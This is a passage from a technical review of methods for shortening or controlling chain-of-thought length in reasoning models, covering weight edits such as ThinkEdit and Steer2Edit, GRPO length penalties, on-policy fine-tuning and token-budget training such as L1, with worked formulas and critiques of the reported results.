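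The average gain over all 15 results is 2.43 points, but nearly half of it comes from one result, the 1.5B model's 17.72-point rise on elementary mathematics. Without that result, the average is 1.34 points. Sun and colleagues read the responses and found that the unedited model sometimes gave its own answer instead of picking one of the multiple-choice options. Much of the rise may therefore come from better instruction-following rather than better mathematics.

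ThinkEdit lengthens most of the shortest chains. In the 8B model, the shortest 5% of GSM8K chains went from 73 to 93 tokens on average, and accuracy in that group rose from 88.92% to 97.08%. On level-5 MATH problems, the average for the shortest 5% went from 618 to 791 tokens, and accuracy rose from 78.64% to 95.61%. But these groups contain different responses before and after the edit. A wrong answer whose chain gets longer can drop out of the shortest 5%, which raises the group's accuracy even if the answer is still wrong.

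Average length over all responses changed little, rising by 3.5% in the 14B model and 3.6% in the 8B model and falling by 6.7% in the 1.5B model. ThinkEdit therefore corrects overly short reasoning rather than saving tokens. The gain of 8 points for about 20 extra tokens suggests that the content of the reasoning changed more than its length. In one problem about handshakes at a curling championship, both the original and edited versions of a model started with a mistake, but only the edited one rechecked its count and reached the correct total of 162.

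In the version published in November 2025, Sun and colleagues edited about 4% of heads, or 0.2% of the parameters. They report gains of 3.34% overall and 6.39% on short chains, up from 2.43% and 5.44% in the first version.

### Turning a steering vector into weight edits

ThinkEdit applies the same full removal to every head it selects and changes no other component. *Steer2Edit* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) varies the size of the edit and also edits MLP neurons. A neuron is a single unit of the MLP that writes a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by the unit's activation. Steer2Edit can also strengthen or weaken other behaviours, such as refusing harmful requests, given a steering vector for them.

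For reasoning length, they took each model's shortest 5% and longest 5% of responses to GSM8K training problems and, for each group, averaged what each layer's attention and MLP blocks add to the residual stream. They subtracted the long average from the short one to get a vector v that points towards shorter reasoning. Because v is computed from what these blocks add, it can be compared directly with the output of a single head or neuron.

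Let W be the weights of one component and h its input, so that its output is Wh. Steer2Edit changes W by a rank-one matrix, the simplest kind of change that isn't zero:

ΔW = λukᵀ

The component's output then changes by λu(k · h). The vector u sets the direction of the change, k determines which inputs trigger it, and λ sets its size.

The edit must change only the component along v, which determines the output direction u. For any vector z perpendicular to v, the change along z is λ(z · u)(k · h), which is zero for every input only if z · u is zero. Since u is perpendicular to every such z, it must lie along v, so u is v scaled to unit length, written v̂.

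To choose the input direction, Sun and colleagues started from how strongly the component already pushes along v for a given input:

s(h) = v · Wh = (Wᵀv) · h

The edit is meant to have its largest effect on the inputs where s(h) is largest, so k should maximize the correlation between s(h) and the change the edit makes to it. That change is proportional to k · h. If k = Wᵀv, then k · h equals s(h), and the correlation is perfect. The method uses this vector scaled to unit length.

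Putting the two directions together shows how close the method is to ThinkEdit. With c = λ / |Wᵀv̂|, the edited matrix is

W + ΔW = (I + cv̂v̂ᵀ)W

The edit multiplies the component's output along v by 1 + c and leaves the rest of the output unchanged. When c is −1, this is ThinkEdit's projection, although the matrices appear in the other order because ThinkEdit treats states as rows and Steer2Edit treats them as columns. A c of 0.5 would increase the output along v by 50%.

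### How large each edit should be

The size of each edit depends on the component's alignment g, the cosine similarity between v and the component's output for its average input. An alignment of 1 means that the component usually pushes straight along v, and −1 means that it pushes the opposite way. Sun and colleagues chose the sizes to maximize the sum, over all components, of

gλ − b[m|λ| + (1 − m)λ²/2]

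The first term rewards strengthening components that help and weakening those that oppose. The rest is an elastic net penalty. Its absolute-value part sets small edits to exactly zero, its squared part limits large ones, and the mixing number m sets the balance between the two parts. Because b multiplies the penalty, a larger b means smaller edits, even though the paper calls b a budget.

For a positive λ, the slope of this expression is g − bm − b(1 − m)λ. Setting the slope to zero gives λ = (g − bm) / [b(1 − m)], which is positive only if g is greater than bm. Negative alignments work the same way with the signs reversed, and any alignment between −bm and bm gives no edit. This is called a soft-threshold rule:

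λ = sign(g) × max(|g| − bm, 0) / [b(1 − m)]

With a budget of 0.5 and a mixing number of 0.4, the threshold is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 and the denominator is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. A component with an alignment of 0.5 gets an edit of (0.5 − 0.2) / 0.3 = 1.0. One with an alignment of −0.5 gets −1.0, and one with an alignment of 0.1 gets none.

The derivation is exact, but it maximizes a proxy that includes neither token count nor accuracy. Those enter the method only through a search for its settings. Sun and colleagues tried five values each for the mixing number, the head budget and the neuron budget, and discarded any edited model that broke down on 20 simple prompts. They then searched more finely around the promising values and ranked the results by how short the reasoning was on held-out data.

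The details of the rule matter a great deal. Replacing the cosine with a plain dot product let components with large outputs dominate, and Qwen3-4B-Thinking's average reasoning length fell to 21 tokens, with an accuracy of 0.13%. Removing the absolute-value penalty meant that almost every component was edited, which raised the same model's average to 22,476 tokens, with an accuracy of 17.63%.

### Shorter reasoning in two models

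Sun and colleagues tested Steer2Edit's effect on length in Qwen3-4B-Thinking and OpenMath-Nemotron-7B, using GSM8K, MATH-500, GPQA and the multiple-choice programming questions in CodeMMLU. The table gives the best configuration for each model.

| Benchmark | Qwen3-4B accuracy | Qwen3-4B mean tokens | OpenMath-7B accuracy | OpenMath-7B mean tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 91.5% | 1,000 | 88.1% | 1,515 |
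| MATH-500 | 92.2% | 4,136 | 94.4% | 3,405 |
| GPQA | 44.4% | 5,299 | 30.1% | 7,821 |
| CodeMMLU | 87.6% | 3,433 | 75.8% | 5,038 |
| Average | 78.95% | 3,467 | 72.12% | 4,445 |

In a separate three-run comparison on Qwen3-4B, the edit cut reasoning from 6,675 to 4,045 tokens (39%) on MATH-500 and from 4,324 to 3,322 tokens (23%) on CodeMMLU.

The full method appears to lose a lot of accuracy on GPQA, although Sun and colleagues describe its accuracy as comparable. One of their test variants used a different input direction and left Qwen3-4B's reasoning close to its original length on MATH-500 and CodeMMLU. That variant scored 67.5% on GPQA, 23 points more than the full method. The gaps on the other three benchmarks were between 2 and 6 points. The edit's direction comes entirely from school word problems, and the edit may remove reasoning that graduate-level science questions need.

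The paper's headline figure is the edit's 12.2% advantage in length reduction over the strongest of three steering methods, not over the unmodified model, at equal average accuracy across the four benchmarks. RepEngineering adds a vector to every attention and MLP block, CAA adds one vector a third of the way through the network, and ODESteer applies an adaptive shift at that same layer. CAA and ODESteer hardly shortened the reasoning, so the comparison is effectively with RepEngineering.

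The paper doesn't specify what the 12.2% is a percentage of. Suppose a model writes 5,000 tokens on average, and steering reduces this to 4,000 at a given accuracy. If the edited model's chains are 12.2% shorter than the steered model's, they average 3,512 tokens. If the edit's saving is 12.2 percentage points larger, 32.2% instead of 20%, they average 3,390.

The steering baselines are also general-purpose methods, so the figure doesn't show that Steer2Edit outperforms Manifold Steering or Lin and colleagues' vectors. The paper compares Steer2Edit with only one length-specific method, Activation-Steered Compression. With a KL limit of 0.001, that method had almost no effect on Qwen3-4B, whose MATH-500 responses went from 6,675 tokens to 6,715. A looser limit might have worked better. Steer2Edit also had up to three settings to tune, while RepEngineering had only its strength.

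### A few heads or many neurons?

The two methods suggest different sources of reasoning length. ThinkEdit points to a small group of heads in the middle layers, while Steer2Edit made most of its edits to MLP neurons spread over many layers. In Qwen3-4B, editing heads had so little effect that Sun and colleagues left them out of the final search. Their search for OpenMath-Nemotron-7B included both heads and neurons, but when they varied one kind of edit at a time, neuron edits accounted for most of the reduction in length.

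ThinkEdit's evidence that a few heads control reasoning length is weaker than its map of scores suggests. The group scored only heads, so the map could not have shown a contribution from neurons. A head's score also measures its average output, not its effect on length, and the first version of the paper has no comparison with editing the same number of random heads. Editing the heads does provide causal evidence, but it changed average length by less than 7% in every model.

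Both accounts could still be right. A few heads may trigger the terse style that ThinkEdit corrects, while many neurons together determine the length of an ordinary chain. The models also differ, since only ThinkEdit used R1-Distill models. Scoring heads and neurons together in the R1-Distill models, then editing each group separately, would show which explanation is correct. So far, there is little evidence that a few heads control reasoning length in general.

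### Weight edits compared with added vectors

An added vector shifts every token by the same amount, while the effect of a weight edit depends on the input, because the edit changes a component's output in proportion to what the component would have written. In the ThinkEdit example, a head that writes nothing along v at some token is unaffected there. Manifold Steering shares this advantage, since it removes more from some states than from others, but it needs an extra step while the model generates text. A weight-edited model runs an ordinary forward pass, so standard software can serve it.

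In exchange, the operator can't adjust the strength as easily. A new steering strength takes effect at the next token, but changing the strength of an edit requires a different set of weights. An operator who wants to offer three reasoning lengths needs three edited models, or has to swap weights between requests. Lin and colleagues' adaptive rule changes the strength within a chain, which an edit can't do.

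It may be possible to select individual components and still adjust the steering strength while the model runs. Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* that steering a whole block is crude because its activations mix useful, irrelevant and harmful features. Their method, AUSteer, changes only selected units at run time. Sun and colleagues compared AUSteer with Steer2Edit only on refusing harmful requests, and found that models edited with Steer2Edit refused more often at a similar level of general accuracy. Each method also selects its own components, so the comparison doesn't show whether Steer2Edit's advantage came from editing weights or from selecting better components.

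## Reinforcement learning with a length penalty

A length penalty works through further training, unlike steering vectors and weight edits. Its effect depends on its size and on how GRPO converts rewards into updates.

### How GRPO converts rewards into updates

GRPO turns the rewards R for a group of rollouts into advantages. The advantage of rollout i is

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of R) / (standard deviation of R)

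Each update makes every token in a rollout more likely if the rollout's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. GRPO also clips updates to limit how much each one changes a token's probability. Many versions add a KL term, which penalizes the model for diverging from a fixed reference copy of itself.

*Think Dense, Not Long* (Peng, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) analyses the simplest length penalty. A correct answer earns a reward of 1 − γ × length, where γ is a small constant, and a wrong answer earns 0. Suppose γ is 0.0001 and a group contains three correct answers and one wrong one. The last column shows what the advantages would be if the group contained only the three correct answers.

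| Rollout | Reward | Advantage | Advantage in the all-correct group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 1,000 tokens | 0.9 | 1.12 | 1.22 |
| Correct, 3,000 tokens | 0.7 | 0.52 | 0 |
| Correct, 5,000 tokens | 0.5 | −0.07 | −1.22 |
| Wrong | 0 | −1.57 | – |

The four rewards have a mean of 0.525 and a standard deviation of 0.334. The reward for the longest correct answer is just below the mean, so training makes that answer slightly less likely. With no length penalty, all three correct answers would have an advantage of 0.58.

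In the all-correct group, the rollouts' rewards differ only because of length, and dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of those differences. The advantages would still be 1.22, 0 and −1.22 if the answers were 1,000, 1,010 and 1,020 tokens long, or if γ were a hundred times smaller. On questions the model always solves, a penalty that is tiny compared with the correctness reward of 1 can therefore affect training as strongly as a much larger one.

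### Two faults in the simple penalty

Peng and colleagues trace the accuracy lost under this penalty to two faults. The first, which they call dilution of the length baseline, appears when the advantage is written out before the division. If n of the G rollouts are correct and their average length is L̄, a correct answer of length L has the advantage

(1 − n/G) − γ(L − (n/G)L̄)

The first part rewards correctness. The second compares the answer's length with (n/G)L̄, which is shorter than the average correct answer whenever the group contains a wrong answer. In the worked group, this baseline is 3/4 × 3,000 = 2,250 tokens. The 3,000-token answer is average length for a correct answer but still loses 0.075 for length. Peng and colleagues conclude that wrong answers cause GRPO to over-penalize correct ones.

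The algebra is right, but the conclusion is only partly right. All three correct answers lose the same 0.075, so the dilution does not favour short ones over long ones. The wrong answer also adds 0.25 to each of them through the first part of the formula, for a net gain of 0.175. The real drawback is that the penalty cuts the gap between right and wrong answers from 1 to an average of 0.7. After the division, the wrong answer also weakens the pressure to be brief, since the gap between the shortest and longest correct answers is 2.45 in the all-correct group but 1.20 in the mixed one.

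The second fault is that the penalty doesn't adjust to the difficulty of the question. With γ at 0.0001, a correct answer of 12,000 tokens earns −0.2, which is worse than a wrong answer. This could easily happen, since R1-Distill 1.5B averaged 12,158 tokens on AIME 2025 in Peng and colleagues' tests. They argue that a penalty mild enough for such questions would be too weak for easy ones.

Their remedy, Dynamic Decoupled Conditional Advantage (DDCA), calculates separate advantages for accuracy and length:

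A = A_acc − βA_len

A_acc is the rollout's correctness, 0 or 1, minus the average correctness of the other rollouts. A_len compares correct answers only with each other, and wrong answers get zero. It takes four steps:

1. Express each correct answer's length as z, the number of standard deviations from the mean correct length.
2. Convert z to a value between 0 and 1 with the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).
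3. Subtract the average of this value over the other correct answers.
4. Multiply by n/G, the share of rollouts that are correct.

In the example group, the sigmoid values are 0.23, 0.50 and 0.77, which give length advantages of −0.31, 0 and 0.31. The accuracy advantage is 0.33 for each correct answer and −1 for the wrong one. With β at 0.2, the totals are 0.39, 0.33, 0.27 and −1, so training now favours all three correct answers and the shortest one most. On a harder question, n/G would be smaller, so length would count for less. DDCA still has the problem of scale, because standardizing the lengths treats a gap of 10 tokens like a gap of 2,000.

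Peng and colleagues tested the two parts of the remedy on R1-Distill 1.5B, training on 2,470 competition problems. Without the n/G factor, accuracy on AIME 2025 was 21.9% instead of 26.5%, while accuracy on MATH-500 hardly changed. This supports scaling the penalty by difficulty, although the 4.6-point difference is less than two AIME problems, and the best AIME score in a separate test of three values of β was only 24.9%. When they calculated the length advantage over the whole group, including wrong answers, MATH-500 answers averaged 3,973 tokens instead of 3,248, with about the same accuracy. Dilution seems to have weakened the length penalty here rather than making it too harsh.

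The plain penalty also had a large effect on GSM8K, the easiest benchmark, where the second fault should have made it too weak. It cut R1-Distill 1.5B's answers from 1,683 to 421 tokens and its accuracy from 81.2% to 76.1%. DeepScaleR's answers shrank from 1,700 to 224 tokens, and its accuracy fell by 9.7 points. Both models lost more accuracy on GSM8K than on any harder benchmark. Normalization is a likely reason, since easy questions produce more all-correct groups, in which GRPO turns any difference in length into a full-strength signal.

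### Delaying the penalty until answers are accurate

Some methods penalize length only where the model is already accurate. Penalizing it on every question can reduce accuracy. In *Stable Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Reasoning*, Dai, Liu and Si (2025) trained Qwen3-8B this way, and accuracy began to fall after about 40 training steps. By the end of training, the model used 90% fewer tokens than the original, but its average accuracy on five benchmarks had dropped from 81.9% to 68.5%. Accuracy fell from 74.1% to 32.1% on AIME 2024 but by less than a point on GSM8K, although answers there averaged only 250 tokens.

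Under their penalty, a correct answer earns 1 − 0.2 × sigmoid(z), with z defined as in DDCA. A correct answer therefore always earns at least 0.8, and even a long one earns more than a wrong answer. Keeping the penalty small did not prevent the collapse.

GRPO-λ processes 128 questions at a time with 16 rollouts each, and ranks the questions by their share of correct rollouts. The top 20%, about 26 questions, get the length penalty, and the rest get the ordinary reward of 1 or 0. Accuracy stayed stable for 100 steps, and the final model averaged 83.4% with 47% fewer tokens than the original. GRPO without a length penalty reached 82.3%.

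GRPO-λ's reported gain of 1.48 points is over the plain-penalty model before it collapsed, when that model had an accuracy of 81.9% and already saved 45% of tokens. Stopping plain-penalty training before the collapse would therefore have achieved much of the same result. GRPO-λ's main advantage is that it makes the stopping point less critical.

The ranking is also relative, so GRPO-λ applies the length penalty to the top fifth of questions even when the model does badly on the whole batch. These questions are the most likely to have groups of all-correct answers, in which normalization amplifies small differences in length. Dai and colleagues don't remove that amplification, but they limit it to a fifth of the questions. They report that accuracy is hard to maintain when the penalty applies to too large a share of questions.

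Li, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *AALC*, tie the penalty to the model's accuracy on a separate validation set. Their length reward is

R_len = 1 − min((validation accuracy / target accuracy)¹²⁸, length / maximum length)

The target starts at 100% and gradually moves towards the best validation accuracy so far. The large exponent keeps the penalty close to zero until accuracy is near the target. The first term is about 0.001 when accuracy is at 95% of the target, 0.28 at 99%, and 1 at the target, where length counts in full.

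AALC multiplies this length reward by one millionth before adding it to the correctness reward. In a group with both right and wrong answers, such a small term has almost no effect. It can matter only when the rollouts are all right or all wrong, because dividing by the standard deviation then magnifies it. Many programs add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, which would reduce the magnification. The formula also gives the length reward to wrong answers. If every rollout in a group is wrong, the shortest gets the highest advantage, so the model may learn to give up sooner on questions it can't solve.

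On MATH, R1-Distill 7B reached 82.9% accuracy with 557 tokens when trained on correctness alone, and 82.8% with 271 tokens when trained with AALC. The original model's 70.3% is a less fair baseline for AALC because a limit of about 1,000 tokens probably cut off many of its answers, which averaged 1,007 tokens. In a separate test on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, making the length reward ten times larger saved only about 30 more tokens and lowered accuracy from 73% to 71%.

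### Penalizing individual steps

All these penalties apply to the whole response, so a crucial deduction in a long response gets the same advantage as a redundant check. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts most of the penalty on steps that contribute little. Its method, SWAP, divides the reasoning into steps of about 350 tokens, with at most 25 steps per rollout. After each step, it measures the log-probability the model assigns to the correct answer, averaged over the answer's tokens. A step's gain g is the change in this value.

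The target length is the median length of the correct answers in the group. If a rollout of length L exceeds the target, its total penalty is

P = λ(L − target) / target

SWAP divides this total among the steps in proportion to e^(−g/τ), where g is a step's gain and τ controls how strongly the division favours useful steps. In the worked group, the target is 3,000 tokens, so with λ at 1 the 5,000-token answer has a penalty of 2,000/3,000 = 0.67. Suppose this answer has three steps and only the second helps, doubling the probability of a one-token answer. Its gain is ln 2, or 0.69. With τ at 1, the three steps have weights of 1, 0.5 and 1, so their penalties are 0.27, 0.13 and 0.27.

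Each step also gets a reward if it raises the log-probability above its previous maximum, so the second step has a net reward of 0.69 − 0.13 = 0.56. SWAP normalizes these step rewards over the correct rollouts, then gives each token the sum of the normalized rewards for its own step and all later steps. It adds 0.3 times this sum to the ordinary advantage for correctness. Wrong rollouts receive only the ordinary advantage.

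The most informative comparison is between SWAP and the same total penalty spread evenly over the steps. On five mathematics benchmarks, R1-Distill 1.5B averaged 53.4% accuracy with either penalty, but it used 4,676 tokens with the even penalty and 3,486 with SWAP. Targeting the penalty therefore saved 25% of the tokens without lowering average accuracy. Li and colleagues did not vary the strength of the even penalty, so a stronger one might have reduced the difference in tokens.

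Training without the length penalty achieved almost two thirds of SWAP's total token saving. The original model averaged 9,775 tokens and 47.7% accuracy. Training it with only the correctness and progress rewards cut the average to 5,726 tokens and raised accuracy to 52.5%. Training limited responses to 12,000 tokens, so unfinished answers probably received no reward, which would have favored shorter responses even without an explicit penalty.

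The measure of usefulness can also underrate useful steps. Checking a correct result adds little to the probability of the answer, so the measure can't distinguish it from padding. A useful step can even lower that probability temporarily, for example by abandoning a method that happened to point towards the right answer.

### Zero reward above a length cap

A simpler design gives a reward of 1 to an answer that is correct and within a fixed length cap, and 0 to everything else. With a cap of 4,000 tokens, the rewards in the worked group are 1, 1, 0 and 0, and the advantages are 1, 1, −1 and −1. This design penalizes the 5,000-token correct answer as much as the wrong one, and rewards the 1,000-token answer no more than the 3,000-token one.

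If every rollout is correct and within the cap, all the rewards are equal and the group has no effect on training. A capped reward therefore doesn't amplify a trivial difference in length unless the cap falls between the two lengths. It works less well on hard questions, because if the only correct answer in a group is too long, all the rewards are 0 and the model learns nothing from that answer. Unlike the budgets in L1, the cap is the same for every question and isn't included in the prompt.

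### Why training lengthens answers to easy questions

Under ordinary GRPO, a question the model always solves has no direct effect on training, because the rewards are all 1 and the advantages are all 0. In *Anti-Length Shift*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tracked the length of a model's answers to questions it solved in every rollout at the start of training. The answers still became longer during reinforcement learning, on both training and held-out questions. Supervised fine-tuning had the same effect. The researchers call this length shift.

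Their explanation is that habits learned on hard questions spread to easy ones because the same weights produce both kinds of answer. Words such as "wait" and "however" often introduce another check or a new approach, which can help on a hard problem. During training, these words became more frequent on both hard and easy questions, but more so on hard ones.

The growth on all-correct questions is good evidence of a spillover, because those questions exerted no direct pressure. The role of the reasoning words is less certain, because longer answers contain more words of every kind and the list includes common connectives such as "so", "then" and "next". Suppressing these words during training, or training only on hard questions, would test the explanation more directly.

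Other experiments suggest that the change in answer length depends on the model. When Peng and colleagues trained R1-Distill 1.5B on correctness alone, its GSM8K answers grew from 1,683 to 1,921 tokens, while its answers on three harder benchmarks got shorter. DeepScaleR's GSM8K answers got shorter under the same training. In Dai and colleagues' experiment, Qwen3-8B's GSM8K answers stayed almost the same length.

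Wu and colleagues counter the shift with Dynamic Outlier Truncation (DOT). It acts only when every rollout in a group is correct, and cuts off any that is much longer than the others. If μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the lengths, the cutoff is

T = μ + 3σ

DOT doesn't cut a rollout if doing so would remove fewer than 32 tokens. After a cut, it recalculates the reward, and a rollout that has lost its final answer gets 0.

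Suppose that 31 of 32 correct answers have 1,000 tokens and one has 5,000. The mean length is 1,125 tokens, the standard deviation is 696 and the cutoff is 3,212. If the cutoff removes the long answer's conclusion, that answer's advantage becomes −5.57, while each of the others gets 0.18. Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards helps here because it turns a rare outlier into a strong signal. But the negative advantage applies to all 3,212 tokens before the cut, some of which may be good reasoning.

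DOT also never cuts anything in groups of ten or fewer rollouts, because no length in a group that small can be more than three standard deviations above the mean. Wu and colleagues sampled 32 rollouts per question, and DOT affected fewer than 0.5% of them. When they lowered the threshold to one or two standard deviations, training collapsed.

On AIME 2024, the full method took R1-Distill 1.5B from 15,498 tokens and 30.0% accuracy to 5,151 tokens and 52.2%. Without DOT's cutoff, the same training gave 6,879 tokens and 51.5%. DOT therefore cut tokens by a further 25%, while the rest of the training recipe accounted for 83% of the total reduction in tokens and nearly all the gain in accuracy. An important part of that recipe was a limit of 8,192 tokens per rollout, which is well below the model's original AIME average and, unlike DOT, also cuts off responses to hard questions.

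#### The loss of entropy

Although DOT changed so few rollouts, it had the side effect of quickly lowering the model's entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads probability over possible next tokens. The model's choice of reasoning words became almost deterministic. This hinders reinforcement learning because a model that always continues in the same way stops producing alternatives it could learn from.

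Wu and colleagues countered it with an existing method called KL-Cov, which finds the tokens whose log-probabilities vary most closely with their advantages, about 0.2% of the total, and penalizes large changes in the model's predictions only at those tokens. Removing KL-Cov lowered AIME 2024 accuracy from 52.2% to 47.9% and made answers about 900 tokens longer. Replacing it with a different policy-optimization algorithm, GSPO, also worked, giving 52.7% accuracy with 5,007 tokens.

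### From GRPO to fine-tuning on short correct answers

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning*, argue that much of GRPO is unnecessary for shortening answers. They start from its update, which, leaving out clipping, has the form

average over rollouts of [Aᵢ × (1/Lᵢ) × Σ ∇ log p(token)] + KL term

Here Lᵢ is the length of the rollout, and ∇ log p(token) is the change in the weights that makes a token more likely. They simplify this in four steps:

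1. Remove the KL term. Its original purpose was to keep a model close to the kind of text on which a learned reward model was reliable, but a program can check answers and count tokens on any text.
2. Stop dividing by the standard deviation, which exaggerates small differences.
3. Stop subtracting the mean reward, so that each rollout's weight is simply its reward.
4. Use the capped reward, which makes every weight either 1 or 0.

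In the worked example with a 4,000-token cap, the four answers' weights start as 1, 1, −1 and −1. Removing the division changes them to 0.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −0.5, and also removing the subtraction changes them to 1, 1, 0 and 0. The update then raises the likelihood of the two short correct answers, and the other two have no effect. This is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, except that the examples come from the current model and change at every step. Zhao and colleagues call it on-policy SFT.

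The paper's summary emphasizes the KL term and normalization, but the result also depends on no longer subtracting the mean reward. This means failed rollouts no longer have negative weights, but it makes little difference on average. Probabilities must add up to 1, so making successful answers more likely makes the others less likely. If a model trains equally on everything it samples, the updates cancel out on average, so subtracting the mean mainly reduces noise. For example, when all four rollouts succeed, GRPO makes no change, while on-policy SFT still trains on all four.

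This cancellation works only if every rollout has the same scale, and the factor 1/Lᵢ gives them different scales. Dividing by each rollout's own length has the same average effect as giving a correct answer a reward of 1/L, so a correct 1,000-token answer counts three times as much as a correct 3,000-token one. In Zhao and colleagues' test, training with this version collapsed after about 250 steps, and both length and accuracy fell close to zero. Dividing every rollout in a batch by the longest length in that batch kept training stable. The method is therefore less simple than it looks from the four steps, because the choice of divisor can act as a severe length penalty.

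Sampling temperature matters for a similar reason. At a temperature of 1, the model samples from its actual probabilities. A lower temperature favours the tokens that are already most likely, and training on those samples makes the model increasingly certain of them. Temperatures of 0.3 and 0.6 shortened answers too much and reduced accuracy, while 1.2 and 1.5 made training unstable.

With a cap of 3,500 tokens, on-policy SFT reduced R1-Distill 1.5B's average length over five benchmarks from 10,178 to 2,186 tokens, while accuracy rose from 59.0% to 59.9%. For the 7B model, length fell from 8,199 to 2,454 tokens and accuracy from 73.3% to 72.8%. The simplified objective can therefore make responses much shorter with little change in accuracy, at least for two models of one family on mathematics.

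The main experiments don't show which simplification helped, because they don't remove the KL term, the normalization and the mean one at a time. Any of these removals, or the different averaging, could explain the improvement. The closest comparison is with ThinkPrune, an earlier method that combines GRPO with a length cap and gave the 1.5B model 56.8% accuracy with 2,806 tokens, but ThinkPrune also differs in tightening its cap in stages.

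Zhao and colleagues have stronger evidence that selecting short correct answers is not enough and that the model has to keep sampling new ones as it changes. They trained another version of the 7B model in seven rounds, each on a fixed set of short correct answers sampled at the start of the round. They used the same filter as in the main method, and each round used as many questions as 50 steps of that method. On MATH-500, this version shortened its answers only modestly and lost substantial accuracy.

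The argument against the KL term is less complete. When a program checks the answers, there is no learned reward model to protect, but a KL penalty can also preserve variety, as KL-Cov did for DOT. KL-Cov limits changes from the model's recent predictions at selected tokens, whereas the term Zhao and colleagues remove ties every token to a fixed reference model. Their results suggest that this broader restriction is unnecessary for the benchmarks they tested. The reward depends only on the final answer and the length, so it does not protect abilities outside those benchmarks.

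Capping the reward also somewhat weakens the case against normalization. One objection was that normalizing the sum of correctness and length obscures which of them caused a difference. A capped reward is a single yes-or-no score, so this objection no longer applies. Normalization still gives extra weight to questions on which nearly all or nearly none of the rollouts succeed. With one success in 32 rollouts, the successful answer has an advantage of 5.57, compared with 1 when half succeed.

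A cap can also shorten answers that were already within it. The 1.5B model averaged 2,533 tokens on GSM8K before training, below the 3,500-token cap, and 696 afterwards. Any two correct answers that fit within the cap get the same reward, so this reduction may be length shift in reverse, with brevity learned on harder questions spreading to easy ones.

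## Training a model to keep to a stated token budget

Length-conditioned training puts the target length in the prompt, so each request can have its own, whereas a length penalty or a fixed cap gives a model one default length. Asking an ordinary reasoning model for a particular length does not work well. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 questions with worked reasoning, then stated a token limit in the prompt. The model kept to the limit in only two of five test runs on AIME 2024. They concluded that it could not reliably count tokens, even with training. When they instead limited the number of reasoning steps, at around 100 tokens each, the model wrote fewer but longer steps, and the total length of its reasoning hardly changed.

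### Forcing the model to stop or continue

Their alternative, budget forcing, has the software that runs the model count the tokens. When the reasoning reaches the limit, the software inserts the marker that ends it, and the model has to answer from what it has written so far. To lengthen the reasoning, the software blocks that marker and adds the word "Wait". In one example, the model had counted two r's in "raspberry" and was about to stop. After "Wait", it reread the question and found the third.

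Forced stopping always keeps the reasoning within the limit, but forced continuation is less dependable. On AIME 2024, accuracy rose from 50.0% to 53.3% after two insertions of "Wait" and peaked at 56.7%, two more problems out of 30 than without them. The improvement levelled off by the sixth insertion, and blocking the marker too often sent the model into loops. A follow-up study, *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025), found that adding "Wait" could raise accuracy, lower it or leave it unchanged, and that on most problems the answer barely changed. It attributes most of the rise in accuracy with length to forced stopping, which would mean that the curve mainly shows the harm of stopping too early rather than the benefit of thinking for longer.

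Another option that needs no training is to sample repeatedly until a response fits the budget. Muennighoff and colleagues needed an average of 655 attempts per response to meet a limit of 3,500 tokens, which defeats the purpose of saving tokens.

### A reward for matching the budget

Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, used reinforcement learning to teach a model to follow the budget itself. Their method, Length Controlled Policy Optimization (LCPO), adds the sentence "Think for N tokens" to each training question, with N drawn at random between 100 and 4,000. If C is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and L is the length of the response, the reward is

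R = C − 0.0003 × |N − L|

A correct answer that misses the token budget nearly always scores higher than a wrong answer of exactly the right length, which scores 0. A correct answer that misses by 500 tokens scores 1 − 0.15 = 0.85, and the score falls below 0 only when the miss exceeds about 3,333 tokens. At 3,500 tokens, for example, it is 1 − 1.05 = −0.05. Misses that large are possible only near the ends of the range, such as when the prompt sets a budget of 3,900 tokens and the model writes 400.

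The penalty for missing the budget applies to both right and wrong answers, so the model learns about length even from questions it always or never solves. The capped reward in the previous section, by contrast, gives no signal when every rollout fails. GRPO amplifies small differences in reward, which was a drawback when the aim was to shorten answers without losing accuracy. It probably helps when the aim is to hit the budget precisely, because even small misses give a strong signal.

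The penalty is the same whether the model goes over or under the budget, so finishing early also lowers its reward. Aggarwal and Welleck call a model trained this way L1-Exact.

### A reward for staying under a maximum

Most users who set a budget want a ceiling, not an exact length. For this purpose, Aggarwal and Welleck trained a second version, L1-Max, with the reward

R = C × clip(α(N − L) + 0.5, 0, 1)

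The clip function sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. The paper gives α only for the first reward, where it is 0.0003. If α is the same here, a correct answer with a budget of 2,000 tokens receives the following rewards:

| Length of correct answer | Exact reward | Maximum reward |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.49 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| 2,000 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 2,500 | 0.85 | 0.35 |
| 4,000 | 0.40 | 0 |

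This is a soft limit because the reward falls gradually instead of dropping to zero at the budget. A correct answer of 2,500 tokens earns more than one of 3,000, so training can move the model towards the budget even when every correct answer in a group runs over. A hard cap can't do this. The 0.5 also ensures that a correct answer slightly over the limit earns more than a wrong one.

The tolerance is a fixed number of tokens, so it is proportionally larger for small budgets. At the same α, a correct answer earns some reward until it exceeds the budget by 1,667 tokens. With a budget of 512, an answer can therefore run to more than 2,100 tokens, about four times the limit, and still earn reward. Shorter answers earn more, which encourages the model to write less, but the reward does not guarantee that a response will stay within its budget.

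### Training L1

Aggarwal and Welleck trained DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview on about 40,000 mathematics questions. They ran 700 steps with the exact reward to get L1-Exact, then another 120 steps to get L1-Max. In the last 120 steps, a prompt could ask for either an exact length or a maximum, and each kind of request had its own reward. To save computing power, they limited responses to about 4,000 tokens during training and 8,000 during testing.

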